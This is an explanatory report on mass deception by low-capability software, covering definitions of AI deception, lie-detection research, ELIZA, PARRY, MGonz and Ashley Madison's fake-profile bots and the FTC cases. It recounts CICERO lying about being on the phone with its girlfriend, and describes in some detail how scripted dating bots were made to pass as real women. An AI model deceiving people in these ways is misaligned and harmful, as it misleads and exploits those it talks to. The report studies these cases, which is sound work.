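# How little capability successful deception at scale has required

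## What deception at scale means and how its success is measured

Deception at scale means that one operation deceives thousands of people or more, or uses mass-produced material to deceive an institution. An operation consists of the software, the people who run it, their accounts and payment channels, and their choice of targets. Examples of deception at scale include scam emails, fake profiles on dating sites, and floods of invented comments to a government agency. Computers have done part of this work for decades, and for most of that time the software could do very little. Much of it followed a script, which is a fixed text or set of rules that determines in advance what to say at each step.

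Capability means what the deceiving system itself can do (understand, plan, adapt, reply) and does not include the skill of the people who run it. If programs with almost no capability have deceived millions of people, it is unclear how much the danger depends on an AI system's capability. This matters in practice because some AI companies require extra safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. Harm that a scripted program can already do falls below any such threshold.

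Most of the current concern is about language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns from large amounts of text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a passage, while an automatic procedure adjusts its internal settings to make the right fragment more probable. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The model composes each reply afresh rather than following a script, and can take account of what the other person has just said.

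There is evidence that this ability matters. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an experiment in which various language models tried to talk a "voter" into supporting or opposing a proposal, with the direction picked at random. Models with stronger general capability succeeded more often, but nearly all the models, including the weaker ones, succeeded more than half the time. The voter was itself a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, so the results may not carry over to people.

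### Deception without intent

In this report, deception means causing someone to hold a false belief that serves the deceiver's ends, whether or not the system that delivers it has intentions. AI researchers often define it similarly. In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues describe it as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They leave the system's own beliefs and goals out of the definition because it is hard to say whether an AI system literally has any. For reducing risk, they think it is enough to ask whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human. A 2025 survey, also called *AI Deception*, likewise sets intention aside and looks at the effect on the receiver.

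*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) breaks deception into steps, which a fake prize email can illustrate. The receiver registers a signal (the email) from a sender who stands to benefit. Such a signal means that a prize is waiting, so the receiver responds fittingly, for example by paying a release fee, but there is no prize. None of these steps depends on what the sender was thinking or whether the sender has a mind.

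Many philosophers hold that deception must be intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) starts from the dictionary, where to deceive is to cause someone to believe what is false. By that definition, a white object that looks coloured under coloured light would deceive. So would a woman who mentions a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, to a friend who thinks of C. S. Lewis. The traditional definition therefore requires the deceiver to intentionally cause a belief that he knows or believes to be false. Thomas Carson, Jennifer Saul and others hold that nobody can deceive by accident, and they use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan are among those who think people can deceive by accident.

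Requiring that the false belief serve the deceiver's ends answers part of this objection, because the white object has no ends and the woman gains nothing from her friend's mistake. In most cases of mass deception, somebody also intended the result. A fraudster who has a program send a million emails is using the program to deceive people, much as a forger uses a letter. The dispute matters more when no person planned the particular falsehood. Language models tend to repeat common human misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Park and colleagues count this imitation as a kind of deception, while a philosopher who shares Carson's view would call it misleading at most.

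The choice has legal consequences too. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes to define deception by AI as an intentional act aimed at distorting a person's understanding or behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. On an ordinary reading of "intentional", a bot that sends a fixed list of messages would fall outside that definition, however many people it fooled.

Whichever side is right about intent, "deceive" is a success verb. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, deception occurs only when somebody has the false belief, so a count of messages sent measures only attempts. Deception also doesn't require a false statement. A person can deceive by wearing a police uniform or a wedding ring and, by the same reasoning, by using a stolen profile photograph. The victim doesn't have to be the person addressed, since people listening in can be the real target.

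### Three false beliefs

Some victims in these cases come to believe that a program is a person, some that an offer is real, and some that many people hold a particular view.

A system does not have to be very capable to pass for a person. Users of ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that mostly turned their own words back into questions, credited it with understanding. Sometimes one sentence is enough to make a system seem human. CICERO, an AI system that Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*, once went offline for ten minutes during a game. When a human player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues, who recount the episode, suggest that the lie may have helped CICERO by making the other player trust it more.

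A fake offer, such as a false parcel notice, can work even on a reader who assumes a machine sent it, because people know that their banks and delivery firms often send automated messages. The logo, the amount and the payment page have to look right, but a person can prepare all three once and reuse them.

People judge how widely a view is held by how many others seem to express it. A reader who sees four thousand letters against a regulation may never read one closely, so no single letter has to be persuasive. The readers are often bystanders to what looks like a conversation among other citizens.

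One false belief can also make another more likely. A lonely man who believes a dating profile belongs to a real woman is more likely to think her invitation to meet is real. Capability might help a great deal with the conversation but hardly at all with the payment page.

### Four measures of success

Reports of successful deception measure success in different ways. The easiest measure is whether people accept contact by opening an email, accepting a friend request or answering a message. It is harder to measure whether their beliefs change. Researchers often express this change as a persuasive effect, which is the average shift in stated opinion, in percentage points, compared with a control group that did not get the message. Fraudsters care about whether people send money or do what they are asked. Governments worry about the effect on society, such as a changed election result or a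 loss of trust in elections.

Success on one of these measures is weak evidence of success on the others. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation with close links to the government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans before the US election of 2016. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, matched the feeds of about 1,500 American users with surveys of the same people taken during the campaign. They estimated that some 32 million Americans may have had the posts in their feeds. Most of this exposure came through retweets by ordinary accounts, so the posts were convincing enough for real users to spread them. The operation therefore did very well on contact, but the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. One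 per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and it fell most heavily on strong Republicans, who had little room to move further towards Donald Trump.

Eady and colleagues acknowledge that the campaign may still have affected society. For example, news of foreign interference may have shaken people's confidence in the election even if the posts changed no votes.

Deception can also do harm while persuading few people or none. Suppose a fraudster sends ten million emails and one recipient in 100,000 pays. A persuasion experiment would not detect an effect that small, but a hundred people would lose money. An agency might recognize a flood of fake comments as fake and still need months to sort them. By contrast, a volunteer who moves five points on an opinion scale after talking to a chatbot may do nothing different the next day.

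### Why people believe what they are told

Simple systems benefit a good deal from their victims' tendency to believe what they are told. According to the truth-default theory of Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, people do not even consider doubting others until something triggers suspicion. Levine regards this habit as sensible because communication could not function without it and most people are honest most of the time, but it also gives liars the benefit of the doubt.

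Typical triggers for suspicion are a hidden motive that comes to light, an inconsistency or a warning from a third party, according to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025). *The Brunswik Lens Model* (2024) describes how a strong enough trigger makes the listener stop believing by default for a time and scrutinise the message, then go back to believing if the evidence of deception falls short. If this is right, a deceiving program only has to avoid arousing doubt for as long as the deception lasts, and a short script leaves few chances for contradiction. Capability would matter more once the victim begins to ask questions.

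People are poor at detecting lies even when they are looking for them. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without special training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. The typical message lasted 52 seconds, usually on video with sound. No group of judges averaged above 73%. Reading a statement instead of hearing or watching it seems to make little difference. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, gave 246 people statements as transcripts, sound recordings or video, and found no significant difference between the formats in how well people told lies from truths.

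The 54% figure depends on what share of the messages are lies. In most of the experiments the share was exactly half, a design that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines using Levine's theory. If the accuracy rates for truths and for lies stayed fixed, a judge who heard nine truths for every lie would be right about 60% of the time, and one who heard only lies would be right 47% of the time.

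The 47% doesn't carry over directly to daily life either. The judges in these experiments knew that lying was a possibility, which people reading a message usually don't consider. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, writes that people in that state believe the truths and are duped by the lies. But the experiments also remove the best defence, which is evidence other than the speaker's behaviour. Levine (2019), in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection Is Superior to Direct Deception Detection*, notes that people outside the laboratory discover most lies afterwards, from such evidence. That may be soon enough to expose a network of fake accounts, but it is usually too late for someone who has wired money.

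Structured interviews and systematic scoring of what a speaker says can raise accuracy to around 70%, but *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* adds that these methods need an interviewer or a trained scorer for each case, which makes them expensive to use on a large scale. The benefit of relying on a single good cue is less certain. *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* (Zickfeld and Elbæk, 2025) rechecked two studies in which people did better with this shortcut, and only one of the results held up.

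The most serious recent challenge to the idea of a truth default concerns news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by a wide margin (1.12 standard deviations), and they were somewhat better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones. Levine's theory would lead one to expect a bias towards trust, but they erred towards suspicion. Pfänder and Altay suggest that the truth default may not apply to news, since many people already distrust journalists and social media. Participants had also been asked to judge accuracy, which itself prompts doubt, and the extra suspicion disappeared when a headline suited their politics. The finding is a good reason not to assume that the public will believe any false headline, but it has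 less bearing on whether someone will doubt that a friendly stranger is real.

Presentation can also change how credible the same words seem. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people short health texts, two true and two false, laid out as a news article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. One of the false texts promoted urine therapy. Participants found the false texts more credible as a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post than as a news article. The researchers had prepared all the material beforehand, so a model's skill in conversation did not contribute to the difference.

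### A bookkeeping formula

A simple formula helps to keep reach and skill apart. It is an aid to bookkeeping and not a finding:

people deceived = people reached × share susceptible × chance of convincing a susceptible person

Suppose that one person in a hundred is susceptible. A scripted bot that reaches 10 million people and convinces 2% of the susceptible ones deceives 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2,000 people. A far more capable system that holds long conversations with 10,000 people from the same population and convinces 80% of the susceptible ones deceives 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.80 = 80. It would have to reach 250,000 people to match the bot.

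These numbers are invented, but the chance of convincing someone can never exceed 100%, so no matter how capable the bot became, it could deceive at most fifty times as many of these susceptible people as before. Reach can grow by a much larger factor, from one person to hundreds of millions.

The formula's weak point is that its terms are not independent. A capable system might persuade people whom a script would never fool, which enlarges the susceptible share, and it might also hold thousands of conversations at once, which extends its reach. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated from simulations that persuading a voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to engage, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Because traditional methods were still much easier to scale, the paper concluded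 that the threat to democracies was small at the time but likely to grow as more people used chatbots.

The formula also leaves out the effort fraudsters spend on people who will never pay, which is central to the security researcher Cormac Herley's model of how they choose their victims. And because the formula counts people, it is a poor guide when the target is an institution. A thousand forged letters to a regulator may need to deceive only the few officials who read them.

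## ELIZA and the chatbots that followed it

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Most histories call it the first chatbot. The user typed a remark on a typewriter connected to a large computer and read the program's reply on the same typewriter. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained how the program worked so that readers would see there was nothing magical about it.

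ELIZA has no built-in knowledge of English. It applies a separate script, and by 1966 there were scripts in Welsh and German too. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, letting patients lead the conversation and mostly reflecting their own words back to them. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 keywords.

### How DOCTOR produces a reply

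A line from the conversation that Weizenbaum published, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", passes through most of the machinery.

1. The program reads from left to right and looks up each word in the script's list of keywords. If it reaches a comma or full stop before finding a keyword, it discards everything up to that point, so "Well" disappears. If it has already found one, it discards everything that follows.
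2. As it reads, it swaps the first and second person. "My" becomes "your" and "me" becomes "you", which leaves "your boyfriend made you come here".
3. "My" is also a keyword, with a rank of 2. When a sentence contains several keywords, the highest-ranking one normally determines the reply, but here "my" is the only one.
4. Each keyword has a list of decomposition patterns, which are templates for splitting the sentence into parts. One pattern for "my" needs a family word such as "mother" or "brother" somewhere after "your". "Boyfriend" is not on the script's list of family words, so this pattern fails. The program then tries a pattern that fits any sentence containing "your". It splits the sentence into the words before "your" (there are none), "your" itself, and "boyfriend made you come here".
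5. Each pattern has several reassembly rules, which are ready-made phrases with a gap for one of the parts. The simplest is "your" followed by whatever came after it, so the program types "Your boyfriend made you come here". The next time the pattern fits, the program uses the next rule, which begins "Why do you say your". It repeats a rule only when it has used them all.
6. Because "my" was the top keyword, the program also prepares a remark for later. It picks one of four forms at random, in this case one that begins "Does that have anything to do with", and completes it with the boyfriend.

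Twelve remarks later, the user typed only "Bullies". The script has no such keyword, so the program simply took the oldest remark from its queue and used it to ask whether this had anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. The result looks like a shrewd connection between the bullies and the boyfriend. When the queue has nothing suitable, the program prints a stock reply such as "Please go on".

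The keyword ranks also help. "Perhaps I could learn to get along with my mother" contains the keywords "perhaps", "I" and "my". "My" ranks highest, and the family pattern produces "Tell me more about your family". The script gives its highest rank, 50, to "computer" and "machine", so a user who brought up computers, the subject most likely to spoil the illusion, would usually get a reply such as "Do computers worry you".

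Weizenbaum pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) that every reply in the published ELIZA conversation except the last responds only to the remark just before it, so the reader supplies any other continuity.

### Why a psychotherapist

Most conversations would quickly expose a program like this, because it knows nothing about the subject and would soon say something absurd. Weizenbaum therefore chose the psychiatric interview, in which one party is "free to assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that the patient makes this assumption herself, whether or not it is true, and that it preserves her sense of being heard and understood.

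Weizenbaum told new ELIZA users to imagine the kind of problem they might take to a psychiatrist and to play the patient throughout, which in effect gave them a script of their own. When they stepped out of that role, he wrote, the program's replies deteriorated remarkably quickly.

Weizenbaum also acknowledged that ELIZA was meant to hide its lack of understanding. He thought a useful system would have to reveal where its understanding ended, so that people could correct it.

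### The secretary and the vice president

The tendency to credit a simple program with understanding or feeling is now called the ELIZA effect, and the usual illustration is Weizenbaum's secretary. She had watched him work on the program for a long time before she asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. In his 1967 account, Weizenbaum says outright that she knew she was talking to a machine. Later retellings often present her as a naive user whom the program deceived. Some add that she was outraged to learn that he could read the records of conversations, but the 1967 account mentions no such outrage.

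So the program did not fool her about what it was. Weizenbaum took her request as a sign of how well it kept up the illusion of understanding, and he may have been right. But she may simply have wanted privacy, as people do when they write in a diary, because her employer was standing beside her while she typed something personal. The story is therefore weaker evidence than its fame suggests, even for the ELIZA effect.

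A better case of deception took place at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research company near MIT. Daniel Bobrow, who led its work on AI, described it in *A Turing Test Passed*, a note from the late 1960s. By his account, a vice president came in one Saturday morning hoping to use a computer for a sales demonstration. A colleague had just got a version of DOCTOR running and had left instructions on the terminal to type messages and end them with a full stop. The vice president took this to mean that the terminal was connected to the one in Bobrow's home.

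The vice president typed that he might be able to make some additional sales, and the program asked why he wasn't sure. After several more such replies he typed "This is ridiculous", and the program asked what he meant. Finally he demanded that Bobrow telephone him, but he forgot the full stop, so the program kept waiting for the end of his message. He took the silence as an insult, woke Bobrow with a phone call and asked why he was being so snotty. Bobrow could only laugh as the vice president read out the conversation, and it took a while to convince him that he had been arguing with a computer.

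The title of Bobrow's note refers to the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge holds typed conversations and tries to tell a machine from a person. The vice president was not trying to tell them apart, because he already believed that Bobrow was at the other end. He took each odd reply as a sign of Bobrow's mood and, as one would expect from someone with a truth default, suspected his colleague of bad manners long before he doubted that a person was replying.

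Both stories rely on one person's account. There is little other contemporary evidence of ELIZA's wider effect on its users. Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that some people "have been very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he didn't say how many, or what he had told them beforehand.

### The recovered program

For about fifty years, hardly anyone saw ELIZA's original code. In 2021, Jeff Shrager, who studies the program's history, and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout among Weizenbaum's papers. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe typing it in, writing a few missing functions and getting it running in December 2024 on a simulated IBM 7094, the computer Weizenbaum had used. With the published DOCTOR script, it reproduced the famous conversation almost exactly. Its replies differed in two places because this version lacked features that the 1966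 paper describes. It also crashes if the user types a number, as in "you are 999 today".

The recovery showed that Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in a language called MAD, with his own extension, SLIP. Computer scientists had long believed he used Lisp, the main language of early AI research. Bernie Cosell, a BBN programmer who was teaching himself Lisp, wrote the Lisp version from the published description, and it spread among universities over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a hobbyist magazine printed a BASIC version by Shrager, only a couple of pages long, which led to hundreds of imitations. Most people who think they have used ELIZA have used one of these copies. The program that misled the vice president was probably Cosell's, so its success did not depend on any special programming skill of Weizenbaum's.

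The code also shows what Weizenbaum meant when he wrote that a "teacher" could improve ELIZA. A user can type a plus sign to leave the conversation and then add or change rules by hand, as Lane and colleagues demonstrate. The program does not learn from conversation.

Shrager (2024) goes further in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, arguing that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret what a machine tells them, not as a chatbot, and that DOCTOR was just the example that came with it. Weizenbaum did propose such experiments in his 1966 paper, including making the program steadily worse to find when people stop believing in it. Shrager also cites an unpublished outline, signed by Weizenbaum, for a paper on understanding and misunderstanding. The argument is plausible, but Weizenbaum never carried out the experiments, and he later gave the historian Pamela McCorduck a simpler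 explanation, that he had wanted a setting where the program's ignorance would not destroy the illusion.

The illusion cannot have taken Weizenbaum entirely by surprise. In 1962 he published "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent", a short article about a program that played a board game. He wrote that whoever creates such a program sets out to fool some observers for some time. He proposed measuring success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they took to catch on. That is close to a measure of deception, and it sets no requirement for how clever the program has to be.

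His concern grew over the next decade. In 1966 he had warned that people increasingly made important decisions based on computer output, and that ELIZA showed how easily a machine could seem to have judgement worth trusting. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* he wrote that even very short exposure to a fairly simple program could produce delusional thinking in normal people. "Delusional" is a strong word for a secretary who knew she was typing to a program. Shrager notes that ELIZA, despite its fame, has only a small place in the book, whose main theme is that AI is dangerous or immoral.

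Researchers did some work of the kind Weizenbaum had in mind. A group at Massachusetts General Hospital ran ELIZA with a different script and found that its plausible conversation often led to disputes about whether the computer was intelligent. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied how users worked to make sense of a chatbot's replies and still felt that they had had a real conversation, but he never published the results.

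### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, developed PARRY to simulate a male patient with paranoid beliefs. The program is more complex than ELIZA. Colby and Hilf (1972) explain in *Can Expert Judges … Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients from a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes?* that it classifies each of the interviewer's remarks as hostile, friendly or neutral. "You belong in a hospital" counts as hostile. The program keeps running levels of fear, anger and mistrust, which hostile remarks raise and other remarks lower. It chooses a reply from lists of ready-made sentences according to the remark, the topic and these levels. If it recognises nothing in the remark, it may ask what the interviewer means or change the subject.

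For the test, eight psychiatrists, who did not know that a program was involved, each interviewed PARRY and a real paranoid patient by teletype, a typewriter linked to a distant machine. Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one of the two interviews was with a computer, and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. The researchers repeated the test with 100 members of a computing society, in case experts on programs would do better than psychiatrists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right, so both groups did about as well as chance.

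The groups were small, and the psychiatrists' result is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 36% to about two-thirds. The design also made it easier for the program to pass. Colby and Hilf did not tell the interviewers that a program was involved, so that they would not ask "irrelevant" questions, and the judges could not ask any questions at all. The researchers acknowledged that PARRY would fail if the judges conducted the interviews themselves.

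Much of the rest of PARRY's plausibility came from its role as a paranoid patient. In one transcript the doctor asks PARRY how it likes the hospital, and it replies that it doesn't communicate very much with others. This would be a strange answer from most people, but a reader could take it as a symptom of the patient's suspicion. Readers explain DOCTOR's evasions in a similar way, as a therapist's technique.

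Some of PARRY's critics called it a conjurer's trick. Colby (1974), in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, conceded that the program was poor at simulating a person in general, but thought it was reasonably good at simulating paranoia and a patient. He also dismissed the question of whether it was a person or a machine as an easy test for a program to pass, because over a teletype "almost anything is accepted as being human".

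His other measurements suggest that capability did make some difference. On a scale from 0 to 9 for disordered thinking, expert psychiatrists gave real patients an average of 2.99 and PARRY 3.78. A version that picked its ready-made sentences at random scored 5.94, so the rules for choosing a reply mattered. In a separate study, raters scored how well PARRY and the patients understood language. A newer PARRY averaged 5.48 and the patients 7.42, so people could evidently see that it understood less. The judges in the 1972 test may have missed this in an earlier version, or noticed it and blamed the illness.

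People interviewed PARRY thousands of times over the ARPAnet, but it was openly presented as a simulation, so the number of interviews reflects their curiosity and doesn't show that the program deceived them.

### MGonz and the man from Iowa

Mark Humphrys was a student at University College Dublin when he wrote a version of ELIZA that insulted people. *How my program passed the Turing Test* (Humphrys, 2008) describes it as having, if anything, less AI than the original. It matches words in the latest message, picks a reply and retains nothing. His fellow students knew it was a program, and found it funnier than ELIZA's usual therapist character.

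In February 1989 he connected the program, now called MGonz, to his account on BITNET, a network that linked universities. It answered messages whenever he was logged out. On 2 May someone at Drake University in Iowa sent a message and stayed for an hour and a half, becoming steadily angrier.

Accidental keyword matches shaped much of the conversation. When the man asked whether there were two people using the account, the program asked when he had last had sex, because "there" was on its list of sexual words. He answered, the program expressed disbelief, and he spent much of the remaining time defending himself. When he asked for something new, "new" matched a list about holidays, and MGonz replied that Paris is a beautiful city. The man remarked that "he said something different", still taking the program for a person.

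He noticed the repetition and complained that "you sound like a goddamn robot that repeats everything", but he supposed that a slow typist had stored his favourite insults on special keys. Like the vice president, he had plenty of evidence but interpreted it to fit what he already believed.

Humphrys attributes much of MGonz's success to surprise. Nobody who sent a message over BITNET in 1989 expected a program to answer, whereas friends who knew about MGonz soon got bored and stopped. Its insults and sexual questions also kept the man too angry to think about what he was talking to. A rude stranger, like a therapist or a paranoid patient, also doesn't have to give sensible answers. Some of Humphrys's classmates had written chatbots with memory and much better sentence analysis, but he thought their replies were dull. The comparison is only suggestive, because he doesn't report that anyone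 tried those programs on unsuspecting strangers.

### Short, few and harmless

One can object that these cases show little. The vice president typed fewer than ten lines and got angry, but came to no other harm. The man in Iowa is one person, and Humphrys mentions several others who reached MGonz without warning and gave up almost at once. People also retell the successes, so if an executive had seen through DOCTOR in thirty seconds, probably nobody would have written about it. These programs would have done worse against anyone with a reason to test them, and in Turing tests since 2023 ELIZA has fooled only a minority of judges.

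The objection is right about scale. No program described so far deceived thousands of people, and without a known success rate we can't estimate how many any of them could have deceived. The objection is weaker against the claim that a very simple program can pass for a person when the other party isn't looking for a program. Failures would matter little to an operator who could contact thousands of strangers, since Humphrys lost nothing when people gave up on MGonz.

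Simple programs can also deceive people in conversations that are not trivial. The psychologist Robert Epstein, who co-edited the book in which Humphrys's account appeared, was fooled by a bot called "Ivana" that he met through online dating. In 2001 and 2002 Jake Kaufman ran a bot called Jenny18 on IRC, a public chat network, where it posed as an 18-year-old woman interested in sexual conversation. According to Humphrys, men told it intimate things and begged for photographs, email addresses and phone calls. Kaufman's background was in music, not programming, and Humphrys judged that the bot contained even less AI than ELIZA. Its strength was its script, which included an excuse for men who wanted to phone (the house had only one line) and 500 ways of saying "Huh?" or "I don't understand".

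## Dating-site bots

The men who chatted with Jenny18 lost no money, but Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people who want affairs, made money from similar encounters. Its owner, the Toronto company Avid Life Media, used tens of thousands of fake women to persuade male visitors to become paying customers. The programs behind these women had far fewer lines than Jenny18, yet they contacted millions of men in about 50 countries.

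Outsiders know how the bots worked because hackers broke into the company's network in 2015. The hackers demanded that the company close the site, and in August they published customer records, internal emails and source code. Annalee Newitz, then editor-in-chief of the technology site Gizmodo, analysed this material with the help of several programmers.

### A profile, a greeting and a paywall

The company's staff called the fake profiles "angels" or "hosts", and the programs that used them "engagers". The first fake woman, Sensuous Kitten, dates from early 2002 and was the tenth member in the database. Her profile said she was having trouble with her computer and asked men to send a message.

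For years, employees wrote many of the profiles by hand. One sued the company, saying she had injured herself creating more than 1,000, though both sides later dropped their claims. Kushner (2016), in *Scammers and Spammers*, quotes a 2013 email in which a manager complained that staff got "writers block" when they made profiles one at a time. The company therefore built tools to assemble them in bulk from old material. The photographs and personal details came from members who had been inactive for at least a year, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016). For the launch in Japan, the company hired people to translate 10,000 lines of text from English-language profiles. It didn't tell the translators what the text was for, but most worked it out.

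Managers paid attention to details that could expose the profiles as fake. In emails that Newitz published in Gizmodo's *The Fembots of Ashley Madison*, an employee asked whether he could reuse photographs in different states. His colleague said no, because members travel and might spot the duplicates. She also objected that a batch of profiles all listed their ethnicity as "Rather Not Say", because identical profiles would look suspicious.

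An engager took over one of these profiles and sent a greeting chosen at random. Newitz's Gizmodo article *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots* prints a list of 29 greetings, many of them repeats or near-repeats. They include "hi", "u busy?" and "anybody home? lol". If a conversation began, the bot had a few longer lines, including one where the woman called herself discreet and said she might meet in person. Newitz could not tell whether the code contained everything the bots could say.

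In comments in the code, the programmers also called for the bots, or "engagers," to start at random times so that they would not all appear at once, and for a chat engager in every state that had non-paying men. Many members could hear from a bot every few minutes.

Men could join, search and receive "winks" for free. To read or answer a message from one of these women, a man had to buy credits, in packages costing $60 to $290. Pressing "reply" took him to a payment page.

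Ashley Madison's bots, called engagers, were supposed to leave a man alone once he had paid. Kummer's *Three unmentionable insights about people, free from Ashley Madison* reproduces Newitz's account of an internal analysis by Haze Deng, a data analyst at the company. Men who had bought credits paid to write to 16 to 18 women on average, and each of those women had about a 35% chance of being an engager. Deng thought this was reasonable because a bot would never reply to a paying member, so it could not lead him on indefinitely.

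The bot therefore had to send only one or two messages, because its task ended when the man paid. This removed the part of a conversation in which people usually detect simple chatbots. A man had to buy credits before he could test a woman with a question, and if she was a bot, he got no answer. He could easily explain the silence, because real women on dating sites often stop replying too. Christopher Russell, a bar owner in Maryland who was going through a divorce, paid $100 for 1,000 credits after receiving messages every day. He told Kushner that when the women didn't write back, "I just figured they're not interested anymore."

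The company considered other methods for customers who had already paid. The code contains a separate bot for men who had bought a "guaranteed affair" for $250. It apparently urged them to spend credits and then passed them to an "affiliate", which Newitz thought was probably a business that supplied a real person to chat with. An engineer also drafted a scheme to pay women 5% of the profit from men they engaged soon after a purchase, though the company doesn't seem to have used it. Both methods suggest that greetings were enough to make the first sale but longer conversations required people.

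### How many men, and how much money

Newitz counted 70,529 female bots and 43 male ones. About 20 million of the site's 31 million male members had received mail from a bot, and bots had started chats with about 11 million. For women, the figures were 1,492 and 2,409 (Light, 2016, *The Rise of Speculative Devices*). The 20 million figure counts men, though Light and others describe it as a count of messages. The database recorded only the date of a bot's latest contact with each member, and the number of messages must have been higher, given how often the bots wrote. The figure doesn't show how many of the men read or believed the messages.

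Newitz had first estimated from the same data that only about 12,000 of the 5.5 million female profiles belonged to real, active women, but withdrew the estimate within days. The leaked database held 4 of about 550 tables. Dates that had seemed to show when members checked their messages actually showed when bots had last contacted them, and the leak contained no record of what human members did.

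The company disputed the reporting too. Reisinger (2015), *Ashley Madison and women*, reports the company's claims that women had sent more than 2.8 million messages in the previous week and that there were only 1.2 paying men for every active woman. In a later article, Newitz estimated that about 5% of all members were real women. The dispute was about the number of real women, which remains unclear, but the evidence for the bots doesn't depend on it.

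In July 2016, after an audit by Ernst & Young, Ashley Madison's new managers confirmed that the company had used bots and said it had stopped entirely by late 2015. The new president added that "bots are widespread in the industry" (Morris, 2016, *Ashley Madison Used Chatbots to Lure Cheaters*).

Ashley Madison's best-known internal figure is that 80% of first purchases followed contact with a bot. Uproxx's *Ashley Madison’s Army Of Fembots Pulled In 80 Percent Of New Business* splits this into 59% of buyers who paid after a bot contacted them and 21% who paid to message a fake account. The figure doesn't show that the bots caused 80% of first purchases, because they contacted so many men so often that a large share of purchases would have followed a bot's message even if the messages had no effect.

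Better evidence comes from Canada, where the company switched off its engagers in early 2011. Income and the share of men who became customers then fell sharply, according to charts from an internal email that Gizmodo published. Income recovered when the company turned the engagers back on. Uproxx puts income at $60,000 a month without engagers and $110,000 with them. If nothing else changed, the engagers brought in a little under half of the Canadian total. The fall and recovery are unlikely to be a coincidence, although this was not a controlled experiment.

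According to the FTC's complaint, the site had 15.8 million male profiles from the United States between 2002 and 2015, but just over 1.4 million American customers paid for anything. Even if all of those customers were men, about nine in ten male profiles never led to a sale. With so few sales, a human sales force might have been too expensive to keep, but an extra "hi" from a program cost the company almost nothing.

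### What the regulators did

In October 2014, the FTC brought its first case against an online dating service. The company, JDI Dating, was based in England and ran 18 websites, including flirtcrowd.com. According to the FTC (2014), new users began receiving romantic messages, apparently from members living nearby, as soon as they set up a free profile. They could not reply without a subscription, which cost $10 to $30 a month. Almost all the messages came from computer-generated profiles that the company called "Virtual Cupids". The only sign of this was a small "v" inside a "C" on the profile page, which users were unlikely to notice or understand.

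JDI also renewed subscriptions automatically without properly telling customers. It agreed to pay $616,165 and to stop misleading users about the profiles, but according to the ABA Journal it admitted no wrongdoing. Its sites continued to use invented women. Kushner later found a notice on Flirt Crowd's homepage saying that the site included fictitious profiles called "Fantasy Cupids", and that writing to one would not lead to a meeting.

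The Ashley Madison case followed in December 2016. The FTC said in its complaint that the site had 28,417 engager profiles in 2014, all but three of them female. This is well below Newitz's count, perhaps because the leaked database also included profiles that were no longer in use. The FTC also said that the practice ended in August 2014 and that customers could not tell an engager profile from a real one because both contained the same kinds of information.

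The complaint also covered the data breach. The FTC alleged that the company had neglected security, displayed a "Trusted Security Award" it had never received, and kept information about people who had paid $19 to have their profiles deleted. The court order imposed a judgment of $8.75 million but suspended most of it once the company paid $828,500 (FTC, 2016). Thirteen states and the District of Columbia received another $828,500. The full settlement was nominally $17.5 million, but the company could not afford it, according to the New York attorney general's statement in Fortune (2016).

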